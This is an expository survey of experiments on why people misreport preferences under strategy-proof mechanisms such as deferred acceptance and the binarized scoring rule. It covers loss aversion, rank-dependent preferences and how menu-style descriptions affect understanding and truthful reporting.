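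Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for places at five invented programmes with ten places each. A place at the best programme earned a $50 gift card, and places at the others earned $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. Unmatched students got $5. The instructions explained that all applicants agreed on which programmes were best, and that programmes chose partly by a test score, which the researchers assigned at random. The instructions also linked to the real match's training material on the algorithm. Every student had some chance at every programme, so any misreport lowered their expected earnings.

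Of the 1,714 students, 399 (23.3 per cent) misreported. About 15 per cent of all students ranked the five programmes in the wrong order, 7 per cent left at least one out, and nearly 2 per cent did both. Misreporters earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for truthful students. Some of that gap arises because students assigned low scores earned less and also misreported more often. At any given score, misreporters still tended to earn less, and the difference was largest for students with high scores, who could have got into the best programmes.

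Students' behaviour in the task seems related to their behaviour in the real match. Among students who admitted misreporting in the match, 33.0 per cent misreported in the task, compared with 22.6 per cent of the others. Students who shortened or reordered their lists in the task had submitted shorter lists to the real match.

These students had experience of only one high-stakes round. They had prepared for the match and submitted a list, but they did not yet know where they had matched, so they had no result to learn from. The study also had no comparison group of similar students who had not been through the match. The high rate of misreporting is still surprising after so much preparation, but we cannot infer from it how people would rank in their fifth or tenth match.

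### Who misreported, and where they got their advice

Being assigned a low score made students more likely to misreport. In the second-lowest tenth of scores, 28.6 per cent misreported, compared with 14.0 per cent in the second-highest tenth. The researchers assigned the scores at random, so differences in ability can't explain this gap. But more able students were also more likely to be truthful, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation on a reasoning test and 5 points for each standard deviation on the medical school entrance exam.

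With the other factors held constant, overconfident students were more truthful, perhaps because they overestimated their chances and saw no reason to play it safe. Women were 8 percentage points more likely than men to misreport.

Students also said where they got advice about the real match. The table compares students who used each source with those who did not.

| Source of advice | Share who used it | Difference in truthful rate | Difference after allowing for other factors |
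|---|---|---|---|
| Medical school | 71.6% | +8 points | +4 points (may be chance) |
| Other students | 62.3% | +4 points | −1 point (may be chance) |
| The match's website | 40.6% | +12 points | +10 points |
| Other sources | 23.6% | +9 points | +7 points |

Students who read the organiser's website did best, and advice from other students did not help once the researchers controlled for other factors. A substantial fraction of the strategies that students said they had been advised to use were wrong. But unlike in the Osaka advice experiment, students chose their own sources, and those who read the official website may already have been more careful. The 10-point difference therefore probably overstates the website's effect.

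Distrust of the organiser explains very little of the misreporting, since 97.3 per cent of students trusted it to run the algorithm honestly. Most students did not trust others to rank truthfully, but they were no more likely to misreport than those who did. Oddly, students who trusted the programmes to rank applicants fairly were 5 percentage points less likely to be truthful.

### Evidence from real admissions

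*The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) reviewed evidence from deferred acceptance markets in several countries. A substantial percentage of participants misreported their preferences, and lower cognitive ability and an expectation of stronger competition repeatedly predicted misreporting. Both patterns also appeared among the medical students.

The clearest field cases again come from programmes that applicants can rank both with and without a scholarship. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found that many highly educated applicants ranked the unfunded version higher, and that weaker applicants were more likely to do so. The applicants had been told in many ways that the mechanism was strategy-proof. They also knew that their lists would not be published, that funding was a sign of ability,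 and that it came with no conditions.

Most of these misreports were harmless. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, collect estimates of the share of such obvious misreports that harmed the applicant: 2 to 8 per cent in Israel's psychology match, 1 to 20 per cent in Australian college admissions and 12 to 19 per cent in Hungarian college admissions. The harmful misreports in Hungary cost applicants $3,000 to $3,500 on average.

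Expected competition may matter partly because an applicant who has almost no chance of a scholarship loses almost nothing by ranking it low. But a truthful list wouldn't hurt her either, so she must have had some reason for changing the order.

### Misreporting to avoid disappointment

One possible reason is that applicants don't want to get their hopes up. If a student ranks a popular school first, she starts to imagine going there, so a place at her second choice feels like a loss. If she ranks the second choice first, she gives up a small chance of the popular school but avoids that disappointment. Economists call this expectations-based loss aversion. Such an applicant may fully understand the mechanism and still prefer an untruthful list.

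A two-school example shows when this happens. School A is worth 10 to an applicant and school B is worth 4. There is a 5 per cent chance that only A will accept her, an 85 per cent chance that only B will, and a 10 per cent chance that both will. If she ranks A first, she has a 15 per cent chance of getting A and an expected payoff of 4.90. If she ranks B first, her chance of getting A falls to 5 per cent and her expected payoff to 4.30.

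Now subtract the cost of disappointment. In the usual model, this cost is

Λ × (chance of A) × (chance of B) × (value of A − value of B)

Λ measures how much more a disappointment hurts than a pleasant surprise of the same size pleases. If Λ is 2, the risk of disappointment subtracts 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 × 6, or 1.53, when she ranks A first, and 0.57 when she ranks B first. That leaves 3.37 for the truthful list and 3.73 for the untruthful one, so she should rank B first. With these chances, the same is true for any Λ above 1.25.

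In general, she should rank B first when the chance that only B will take her exceeds the chance that only A will by more than 1/Λ. So misreporting should become more common as the better school gets harder to get into, as the field studies found.

Meisner and von Wangenheim also derive a prediction about the order of the list. Suppose an applicant's true order is A, B, C, D and she puts C first to avoid disappointment. The two schools she prefers to C must then appear in reverse order, so she could submit C, B, A, D but not C, A, B, D. Confused applicants would have no reason to follow this pattern. Meisner and von Wangenheim report that the pattern fits the most common misreports in Li's ranked-list experiment, though they believe that mistakes and loss aversion both play a part.

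Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019) reanalysed the same data in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. They found that a model with loss aversion fitted the choices better than one without it, even though they used levels of loss aversion that explain people's attitudes to risk elsewhere.

### Two experiments on disappointment

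*Deferred Acceptance with News Utility* (Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory with 196 Cornell students and 304 applicants who had taken part in Israel's psychology match. Each person faced ten problems, each with five schools worth different amounts of money. They knew the score each school required but not their own scores, so the researchers could make a problem more competitive by raising the requirements.

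The researchers assigned people to one of four versions of deferred acceptance. In three, people had to submit a list in advance or choose where to apply. In the fourth, schools made offers one after another, and people could hold one offer at a time. Loss aversion should cause no misreports in this version, because people choose between offers they already have and so don't risk disappointment by accepting the better one.

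| Applicant's position | Predicted misreports, three versions | Observed misreports, three versions | Observed misreports, offers version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 24–31% | 33–48% | 19% |
| Medium | 12–24% | 30–37% | 16% |
| Strong | 0% | 19–22% | 16% |

Misreports rose with competition in the three versions where the theory predicted they would, and hardly changed in the fourth. The types of misreport the theory predicted were also the common ones. But 16 to 22 per cent of people misreported even where the theory predicted nobody would, which Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues attribute to confusion, careless choices or other causes. Each person did the ten problems in random order, so the results compare easy and hard problems, not early and late rounds.

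Confusion could also produce some of the pattern that looks like loss aversion. Someone who thinks the immediate acceptance rule applies will worry about wasting her first choice on a school out of reach, and will worry more when competition is stronger. She could not make this mistake when choosing between offers she already had.

Chen, Katuščák and colleagues (2025), in *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?*, therefore removed as many sources of confusion as they could. Their 421 participants, mostly students in Aachen, ranked two institutes that paid €10 and €4. Participants knew the exact chances of each institute having an opening and were guaranteed a place at one of them, so ranking the €10 institute first was never risky.

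For half of the participants, the chances were those in the example above, where anyone with a Λ over 1.25 should misreport. For the other half, the two institutes were about equally hard to get into, and only people with a Λ over 10, who are very rare, should misreport. In the first group 7.5 per cent misreported, and in the second 3.8 per cent. The difference of 3.7 points could be due to chance, and the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 8 points. Misreporting rates in ordinary matching experiments range from 14 to 75 per cent, so Chen and colleagues conclude that disappointment is a minor cause of misreporting.

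In the standard model, disappointment should affect rankings as much when €6 is at stake as when a career is, because the difference in value between the two schools multiplies both the expected gain from a truthful list and the expected disappointment, and so cancels out. A defender of the theory who thinks careers are different would have to argue that Λ itself is larger for careers than for small sums. That is possible, but Rees-Jones and Skowronek found no sign that expectations mattered in their task either. They asked half of the medical students where they expected to match and reminded them of the answer just before they ranked. This made no difference to how many were truthful, although the reminder was mild and may not have changed how anyone felt.

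### Caring about one's place on the list

Meisner models another possibility, that people enjoy getting something they ranked high, whatever they expected. Suppose a backpack is worth $10 to someone and a bottle is worth $8, and she gets an extra $3 of pleasure from getting whatever she listed first. She has a 20 per cent chance of the backpack and can always have the bottle. Listing the backpack first gives her 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 8, or $9 on average, while listing the bottle first gives her $11 for certain.

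Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, tried to measure this pleasure directly. Chen and colleagues could not have separated it from disappointment, since both would have led to the same choices in their experiment. Kloosterman and Troyan needed real objects, because a sum of money is worth the same wherever one ranks it. They asked 200 students at the University of Virginia how much money they would accept in place of each of 20 objects. The students then ranked five of these objects, including a backpack, a water bottle and a set of pens, and a mechanism gave each student one of the five. Afterward, the students gave a new valuation of the object they had received. If people care about rank, their valuations should have risen more for objects they had ranked higher.

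Half of the students used random serial dictatorship, a simple case of deferred acceptance and the ranked-list version of turn-taking that Li tested. In this group, valuations rose by an average of $2.87 for a first choice and fell by $0.69 for a fifth choice. The other half used the immediate acceptance mechanism, and their averages showed no clear pattern. When the researchers controlled for students' initial valuations, risk attitudes and other characteristics, they found a link between rank and valuation in both groups. The link disappeared when they also controlled for which object each student had received and treated each rank separately. Students who got their first choice had often received the backpack, so it is hard to tell whether they were pleased to get their first choice or pleased with the backpack itself.

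The rise could also come from a change in taste rather than pleasure in a high rank. A student who came to like the bottle more between the two valuations would have ranked it higher and valued it more afterwards, so her ranking would have reflected her new opinion without causing it.

Under random serial dictatorship, only about 40 per cent of students ranked the objects in the order of their first valuations, compared with about 60 per cent in Li's experiment, where the objects had assigned money values. Kloosterman and Troyan note that preferences about rank would produce such a low rate. Uncertainty about the objects' worth would also produce one, and the shaping experiments suggest that many people are unsure what things are worth to them.

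### Parents as participants

Nearly all school-choice experiments use students, although parents usually rank the schools. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents around Colchester, England, 108 of whom used deferred acceptance. Another 216 participants, all students, also used it. Participants competed in groups of 18 for 18 places at seven schools. A first choice paid £55 and a last choice £2, or half as much for some of the students. Everyone saw how many applicants had priority over them at each school and how many had it as their favourite.

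Under deferred acceptance, 26 per cent of parents and 22 per cent of students ranked all seven schools truthfully. The parents' rate is far below the 77 per cent among medical students, but the comparison isn't fair because the parents had to put seven schools in exactly the right order and could see that some were out of reach.

About 88 per cent of the parents had passed a quiz on the mechanism, which Freer and colleagues take as evidence that gross misunderstanding was not the problem. But *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, found that people can learn to work out the results of deferred acceptance without understanding that truthful ranking is safe.

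The parents mostly avoided the most obvious error. Some participants were certain to get their favourite school if they ranked it first. Only 1 of 24 parents in this position under deferred acceptance failed to do so, compared with 16 of 48 students. Of the roughly 80 parents who misreported, 14 got a different school as a result, and all 14 got a worse one, on average more than two places lower in their true order. The other misreports, like Ana's second one, changed nothing for the parents who made them.

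People with higher reasoning scores were less truthful in this experiment, the opposite of what Rees-Jones and Skowronek found. They may have used the information about priorities to work out which schools they had no chance of getting, and then not cared where they ranked those schools. Under deferred acceptance they got slightly better places than the others, so their misreports can't have done them much harm. In the medical students' task, participants had a chance of getting into every programme, so every misreport carried a risk.

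Freer and colleagues also gave parents two mechanisms that can reward misreporting. The first starts from deferred acceptance and then adjusts the result to give people schools they like better. The second ignores priorities and assigns people to schools that rank as high as possible on their lists, on average. Parents were truthful about as often as under deferred acceptance, at 29 per cent under the first and 23 per cent under the second, but misreporting harmed more of them. It harmed 13 per cent of all parents under deferred acceptance, 27 per cent under the first mechanism and 41 per cent under the second, where another 6 per cent gained from it. A city might therefore have good reason to choose deferred acceptance even if most parents will not rank truthfully.

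Like the medical students, the parents ranked only once and got no feedback beforehand. Freer and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Cerrone and others, in which people used the same mechanism for 20 rounds with fixed preferences. Under deferred acceptance, 44 per cent of reports were truthful. Under several versions of the adjusted mechanism, 67 per cent were truthful, but this rate stayed flat over the 20 rounds. Truthful ranking is not a dominant strategy under that mechanism, so the flat rate does not necessarily mean that people failed to learn.

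## Five descriptions of one matching mechanism

Most of the Colchester parents passed a quiz on their mechanism but still misreported. An organiser can explain how a mechanism produces its results, or why a truthful ranking is safe. Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Ishai and Thomas (2024) compared the two approaches in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*. Their 542 participants all used deferred acceptance but received different descriptions of it. Two of the five descriptions rely on the idea of a menu.

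### A menu that your own report cannot change

A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could still get once everyone else has submitted their reports. A menu description explains how the organiser works out her menu from those reports and then gives her the item on it that she ranked highest. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, proposed this format because it makes the argument for truthful reporting very short. A person's report cannot change her menu, and a truthful ranking gets her the best item on it.

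In a second-price auction, the menu has two entries. A bidder can win and pay the highest rival bid, which Gonczarowski and colleagues call her "price to win", or get nothing and pay nothing. A bidder who values the item at 50 does better to win if her price to win is 30, and to go without if it is 55. Her bid is an instruction to buy at any price below it, so a bid of 50 gets her the better entry in both cases.

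The format suits every strategy-proof mechanism. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when everyone always gets their favourite item from their menu, which is the list of what all their possible reports would get them. If a truthful report gets you your favourite item on the menu, no other report can do better. Conversely, if a mechanism is strategy-proof, a truthful report does at least as well as any other, so it gets you your favourite item on the menu.

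This suggests a crude way to find the menu. You run the mechanism once for each school, as if you had listed only that school, and the menu is the set of schools that admit you. The result is correct, but 20 schools require 20 runs, and Gonczarowski and colleagues suspect that many people would find such a description confusing or implausible.

The ordinary description of some mechanisms is already a menu description. In the ranked-list version of turn-taking that Li tested, the menu is whatever remains when your turn comes. Some of his participants still misreported their preferences, so some people can miss the argument for reporting truthfully even when the description is only one sentence short of stating it.

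### Finding the menu under deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance is harder because your proposal can displace someone who then displaces someone else. Gonczarowski and colleagues found a description that needs only one run. In this hypothetical run, you are left out and the schools propose to the students. You earn admission to every school that ends up with an empty place or with a student who has lower priority there than you. You then get the school you ranked highest among those.

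The three applicants from the residency example show how this works. Ana and Ben prefer A, then B, then C, and Cy prefers B, then A, then C. School A's priority order is Ana, Ben, Cy, and school B's is Ana, Cy, Ben. All three applicants rank C last, so C's priorities make no difference.

| Applicant | Imagined match without that applicant | Menu | Result of a truthful list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A takes Ben, B takes Cy, C is empty | A, B, C | A |
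| Ben | A takes Ana, B takes Cy, C is empty | C | C |
| Cy | A takes Ana, B takes Ben, C is empty | B, C | B |

Ben's menu contains only C, so he gets C whatever list he submits. Ana's menu contains all three schools, so if she lists B first, she gets B and gives up A. If B gave Cy priority over her, B would not be on her menu, and listing it first would not hurt her.

The schools must propose in the imagined match, because if the students propose, the menu may include schools that would reject you. Suppose Dov prefers school P to Q, and Eve prefers Q to P. P's order of priority is Eve, Fay, Dov, and Q's is Dov, Fay, Eve. If the students propose while Fay is absent, Dov gets P and Eve gets Q. Fay has higher priority at each school than the student matched there, so both schools appear on her menu. But if she applies to P, it rejects Dov, who then applies to Q and displaces Eve. Eve then applies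 to P and displaces Fay. Neither school is open to her. If the schools propose instead, P gets Eve and Q gets Dov. Both have higher priority than Fay at those schools, so her menu is empty.

The table also shows a drawback of menu descriptions. School C has one place but appears on all three menus, and Ben's description doesn't explain why he won't have to share it. The imagined matches may also differ from the real one, since Ben holds a place at A in Ana's calculation but ends up at C. The usual description makes it obvious that each place goes to one person, but people have to work out for themselves that reporting truthfully is safe.

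With top trading cycles, an organiser can make both points at once. Each student points to her favourite remaining school, each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority, and students in a closed loop get the schools they point to. The order in which the organiser clears the loops does not affect the result, so any loop that includes you can be left until last. The schools still available at that point are your menu. You take your favourite, and the procedure continues as usual.

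Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that no similarly small change works for deferred acceptance. The usual procedure reads down each applicant's list and keeps track of one tentative match. The company that runs the residency match's software shows these steps in a video by crossing programmes off lists and highlighting the current match. A procedure that read down the lists, produced everyone's result and also revealed your menu along the way would have to store nearly all the preferences of all the applicants. An organiser who wants people to see both properties of deferred acceptance probably has to give them two descriptions.

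### Five versions of the same task

Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Ishai and Thomas tested whether such descriptions help. Participants submitted rankings in ten paid rounds with little feedback, then took a test of whether they understood that truthful ranking was safe. Some learned the procedure, in either its usual form or its menu form. Others learned only the property of strategy-proofness, either in words based on its textbook definition or through a stripped-down menu description. Participants given the stripped-down description learned that a menu existed, that their own ranking could not affect it and that they would get their highest-ranked item from it, but not how the organiser calculated it. One group received no information about the mechanism.

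| What participants learned | Average score on the test of understanding | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 54% | 48% |
| Procedure, usual description | 56% | 56% |
| Procedure, menu description | 58% | 50% |
| Property, textbook wording | 62% | 53% |
| Property, menu wording | 71% | 59% |

The uninformed group scored a baseline of 54 per cent on the test. Learning either form of the procedure raised the score by no more than 4 points. The stripped-down menu description raised it by 17 points, about twice the gain from the textbook wording. Both wordings convey the same property, but people reading the textbook version have to compare their ranking with every other ranking they might submit, whereas the menu version only requires them to picture choosing from a set that is already fixed.

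The effect on rankings was smaller. People who received the menu wording ranked truthfully 11 points more often than those who received no information, but only 3 points more often than those who learned the usual procedure. The five groups averaged 108 people. In the earlier experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues, the truthful rate in groups of 100 had a standard error of about 3 or 4 points. If people varied about as much here, the 3-point gap could easily be chance, but the 11-point gap probably is not. The evidence that the menu wording improves understanding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it produces more truthful rankings than other descriptions.

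Nearly half of the rankings in the uninformed group were truthful, although people ordering even three items at random would be truthful only one time in six. People naturally fill in such a form by listing things in the order they like them, a habit Guillen and Veszteg relied on when they reversed two mechanisms in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*. So when 48 or 56 per cent of rankings are truthful, many of them come from people who do not know why truth is best, and the test of understanding helps to distinguish these people from those who do.

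Strategy-proofness also does not closely predict how truthfully language-model agents report. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that the agents were truthful much more often than people under deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted variant. But the agents were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under the adjusted variant, which is not.

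### Why people who can run the procedure miss its property

After training in the procedure, 76 per cent of participants could compute an outcome unaided at the first attempt, so poor teaching does not explain their low scores. They had learned to work out the match from a given set of lists, but the test measured something else.

Strategy-proofness is harder to check than an outcome is to compute, because it is a claim about every possible set of lists rather than one. To check it by brute force in the three-school example, Ana would have to consider the 36 combinations of lists that Ben and Cy could submit, and in each case compare her truthful list with five others. Those 180 comparisons would cover only one set of priorities. The alternative is a general argument about chains of rejections, but the usual proof is technical enough that economists publish it in journals, and nobody would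 expect a participant to produce it from a few worked examples.

People also bring expectations from situations that look similar. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that many treat a second-price auction as haggling, where a buyer's offer affects the price. People may likewise treat deferred acceptance as a job search, where someone else can take a good job while you pursue one you are unlikely to get. A person can follow each step of the procedure correctly and still hold this belief, because an ordinary worked example does not show what she would have got with a different list.

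The full menu description's small effect is more surprising. It contains everything needed for the one-sentence argument, but people who learned it scored only 58 per cent. They had to imagine a match without themselves, reverse who proposes, compare priorities and then pick a school. Participants found this harder to follow than the usual description, although many did learn it. Someone concentrating on how to calculate the menu may not notice that her own ranking plays no part in it. Removing the calculation raised the score by 13 points, so the details seem to have made the ranking's irrelevance harder to see.

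The Aachen experiment on disappointment used the menu format but left out the calculation, so it suggests how people behave when they only have to choose from the menu. Very few participants misreported, but the task was so simple in other ways that this result can't be attributed to the menu format alone.

The stripped-down description requires participants to trust the organiser more than the full one does. A reader of the full description could in principle check her own result if she had everyone's lists and priorities. Someone who learns only that a menu exists has to take the organiser's word that it does not depend on her ranking. The residency match used to rely on trust more openly. It introduced its video by telling applicants that research on the algorithm had led to a Nobel Prize and that they should rank programmes in their true order. The menu wording at least gives people a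 reason why truthful ranking is safe, but a suspicious applicant could doubt the reason as easily as the advice. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest giving people both descriptions.

### The understanding threshold

In the 2024 experiment, truthful ranking was common only among people who scored above roughly 75 to 80 per cent on the test of understanding. Below that level, people with somewhat higher scores did not rank much more truthfully.

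A threshold makes sense if people misreport because of one remaining doubt. Suppose someone accepts that truthful ranking is usually fine but thinks there must be an exception when her favourite school is very popular. She would answer many of the questions correctly but still misreport in the cases where people are most tempted to. Her behaviour would change only once she stopped believing in the exception.

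Such a threshold would also explain why a large gain in understanding produced only a modest gain in truthful ranking. Even the best group's average score, 71 per cent, was below the threshold. Suppose people above the threshold rank truthfully 85 per cent of the time and people below it 45 per cent. A description that moved a quarter of the group across the threshold would raise the truthful rate by 10 points. A description that raised everyone's score from 54 to 70 per cent would hardly change the rate, because everyone would still be below the threshold.

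But the threshold comes from comparing different people. Those with high scores may have been more able or more careful to begin with, as with the perfect scorers on the Osaka hint quiz. The test also came after the ten rounds, so the questions might have led someone who had ranked truthfully out of habit to conclude that this must have been the right thing to do.

The comparison between groups is safer evidence because the researchers chose what each person learned, but it only partly supports a causal link. The menu wording raised both understanding and truthful ranking, as one would expect if understanding leads people to rank truthfully. The usual description of the procedure, however, raised truthful ranking by 8 points and understanding by only 2. Either that 8-point difference is partly chance, or a description can change rankings without teaching people why truthful ranking is safe,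 perhaps by making the task feel less mysterious. To test the threshold itself, researchers could give further teaching to randomly chosen people until they scored above 80 per cent, then compare their rankings with everyone else's.

The ten rounds also can't show whether people learn from their results, because participants got too little feedback to find out what a different ranking would have got them. A participant who kept misreporting might have been unable to learn from experience, or might have had no useful experience to learn from. Having more rankings per person let the researchers measure each person's behavior more precisely, but to study learning they would have had to show some participants their full results, and ideally what a truthful ranking would have earned.

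### An earlier test with votes and bids

Gonczarowski and colleagues had tested menu descriptions on two simpler mechanisms in an earlier experiment. Unlike in the later one, participants saw their result and earnings after every round. In February 2022, 200 Americans recruited online played ten rounds of a voting game and then ten rounds of a second-price auction. In each game, half of the participants read the usual description and half read a menu description. A computer drew the other players' votes and bids at random, and nobody received strategic advice.

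In the voting game, three people each voted for a number from 1 to 5, and the middle vote won. Each participant had an ideal number and earned less the further the winning number was from it. Voting for your ideal number is a dominant strategy, though the usual description (sort the three votes and take the middle one) does not make this obvious. In the menu description, the other two votes and every number between them were "obtainable", and the obtainable number closest to your own vote would win. If the others vote 2 and 4, you can get 2, 3 or 4. If your ideal is 3, you get it by voting 3, and any other vote gives a worse result.

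| | Usual description | Menu description |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful votes | 70% | 80% |
| People who voted truthfully in all ten rounds | 26% | 52% |
| Bids within 10 cents of value | 37% | 34% |
| Bids within 50 cents of value | 69% | 67% |

The menu description clearly helped in the voting game, doubling the share of people who were always truthful. But average earnings rose only from $2.83 to $3.00, which could be due to chance. Eleven people dropped out while learning the menu description and 5 while learning the usual one, which weakens the comparison. If all of them had stayed and voted at random, the rate of truthful voting would be 74 per cent with the menu description and 67 per cent with the usual one, a gap that could also be due to chance. The share who were always truthful would still differ widely, at 47 per cent and 25 per cent.

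The menu version was also harder to follow. Only 68 of 100 people answered all the comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 88 for the usual version. Those 68 voted truthfully 87 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the other 32. With the usual description, people who made no mistakes were hardly more truthful than those who did (70 and 67 per cent). One would expect this pattern if understanding the menu, but not the usual procedure, reveals the mechanism's property. However, the harder questions may simply have been better at identifying able people.

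In the auction, the menu description made no difference. Gonczarowski and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The two descriptions may have been too similar, since the menu version mostly reorders the sentences of the usual one, whereas in the voting game it changes the whole calculation. The menu description may also have confused people. In the comprehension questions, 18 people in the menu group gave their own bid as the price they would pay, compared with 8 in the other group, although the researchers had hoped the menu description would prevent this mistake. They note that someone who read the description's first sentence hastily might think the price to win was just the highest bid.

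Practice seemed to help in the auction. Across both descriptions, the share of bids within 10 cents of value rose from 31 per cent in the first five rounds to 43 per cent in the last five. In the voting game, the corresponding share rose only from 73 to 76 per cent, which could be chance. The improvement in the auction contrasts with the persistent overbidding in Houston, but most bids were still more than 10 cents off. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning from results and how much from getting used to the screen and its 30-second time limit.

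### A menu for top trading cycles

Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2025), in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, arrived at the same idea independently and tested it with top trading cycles, using applicants and job positions. Their description raised the rate of truthful reporting, more so for people who were good with numbers.

Katuščák and Kittsteiner succeeded even though they used the crude method of finding the menu, which requires imagining one run of the mechanism for each position. Gonczarowski and colleagues had avoided that method as too cumbersome for real participants. Katuščák and Kittsteiner also gave a short summary of the property, much like the stripped-down description that worked best for deferred acceptance. The summary may explain most of their success, with the longer calculation included for anyone who wanted to know where the menu came from. The different mechanism may also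 matter, so it would be useful to test the summary and the calculation separately under top trading cycles.

Both this experiment and the voting game suggest that menu descriptions help most among people who understand them quickly. This complicates one of the main arguments for strategy-proof mechanisms, that they protect families who are bad at strategy from those who are good at it. If a new description teaches only the more numerate parents that truthful ranking is safe, it could raise the average rate of truthful ranking while widening the gap between families. In the voting game, at least, people who struggled with the menu description voted truthfully about as often as people who had read the usual description, so the gap grew because others improved.

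## A belief-reporting rule that works worse when explained

The menu description of deferred acceptance worked best when the researchers left out the calculation. Economists found a similar effect when they paid people for stating a probability. They gave everyone the same payment rule, questions and prize, and changed only what they told people about the payments. People who saw the payments in full were the least truthful. The rule is not an auction, since nobody competes, but the experiment is relevant to auctions because it isolates the effect of the explanation.

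### How the rule rewards the truth

Economists often need to know how likely people think an event is, and they pay for accurate answers so that people take the question seriously. An older method, the quadratic scoring rule, pays an amount that depends on the report and the outcome. Under that rule, a cautious person can make her earnings safer by reporting a probability closer to 50 per cent than the one she believes. The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, instead uses the report and the outcome to set her chance of winning a fixed prize. Disliking risk then gives her no reason to misreport, and the rule soon became the preferred method.

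Someone who reports a probability *q* for an event has a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning the prize if the event happens and a 1 − *q*² chance if it does not. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.3.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it does not | Overall chance, given her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 (truthful) | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
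| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For a person who believes *p* and reports *q*, the overall chance of winning is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when the report is truthful. A report that is off by 0.1 lowers the chance by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents if the prize is $8.

A report of 0.4 also looks safer than the truth, because it raises the worse of the two chances from 0.51 to 0.64 and lowers the better one only from 0.91 to 0.84. But the 7-point loss outweighs the 13-point gain, because it comes in the case that is more than twice as likely.

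Unlike a truthful bid in a second-price auction, a truthful report under the binarized rule is best only on average. If the event happens, a report of 1 would have won for certain, and if it doesn't, a report of 0 would have. A person who considers each case separately will therefore find a better report than 0.3 in both.

### Repeating a number one has just read

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the rule on students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a student saw a red urn and a blue urn and read the chance that the computer would select the red one, such as 3 in 10. She then used a slider to report how likely she thought the red urn was. To answer truthfully, she only had to repeat the stated chance. She also made two more guesses after seeing balls from the selected urn, which took some inference. The prize was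 $8.

The researchers told all the students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. They then gave groups of about 60 students different amounts of detail.

| What students learned besides the assurance | Misreports, all rounds | Misreports when the known chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the payment rule | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A short description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
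| The description, the two chances of winning for any report, and feedback | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| All of that, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

With full payment information, only 15 per cent of students repeated the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50 per cent of those who learned nothing about the payments. The error rate stayed about the same across the rounds. Most errors were not small slips, and the average miss was 17 percentage points. Even when misses of up to 5 points are not counted as errors, the error rates are 31.2 per cent with full information and 16.2 per cent without any, according to the *Online Appendices* by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022).

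The extra errors were mostly towards 50 per cent. When the known chance was not 50 per cent, 28.3 per cent of fully informed reports moved towards the centre, compared with 5.8 per cent of uninformed ones. The gap was much smaller for reports that moved towards the nearer extreme, at 17.2 and 10.8 per cent, and could be random. Danz and colleagues also treated each report as an average of 50 per cent and the truth, and estimated how much weight the students put on 50 per cent. The weight was 22 per cent with full information and close to zero without it. It was larger for chances of 20 and 80 per cent than for 30 and 70, as expected if the safer-looking trade tempted people. Someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 gains 15 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 5 if it does.

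The same happened when students had to work out the answer. In the later guesses, where the correct answer was some way from the centre, 11.6 per cent of reports from fully informed students were exactly 50 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent of those from uninformed students.

### Why the payment figures changed people's answers

Some students misreported on purpose. One wrote afterwards that a report near 50 per cent gave a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected, and that this suited someone who disliked risk. This reasoning is wrong under this rule because the only risk is not winning, and a truthful report minimizes that risk. Students who avoided risk in a separate set of choices were no more likely to misreport than other students.

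The calculator was meant to correct this. A student entered what she believed, and it worked out her overall chance of winning for every possible report, so she could see that a truthful report gave her the best chance. It removed the pull towards the centre, but students who used it still misreported more often than students who had seen no payment figures. It seems to have helped mainly those who did well on a short reasoning test. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), calls the attempts to correct the bias "somewhat successful".

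From these groups, Danz and colleagues estimate that 38 per cent of the fully informed students' errors away from the centre would have happened anyway. They attribute 25 per cent to a failure to combine the two chances, and the remaining 37 per cent to something else about the payments, such as a wish to have a decent chance in both cases. The split is rough because it assumes that the calculator eliminated every failure to combine the chances, which is unlikely if only the better reasoners benefited much from it.

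Another group of 60 students started with only the assurance, but after each round they saw which urn the computer had selected and the chance of winning their guesses had earned. They misreported 21.7 per cent of the time in the first two rounds, similar to the uninformed students, and 34.2 per cent in the last two. Within four rounds, their error rate had reached that of the fully informed group. Experience made them less truthful, even though the task stayed the same.

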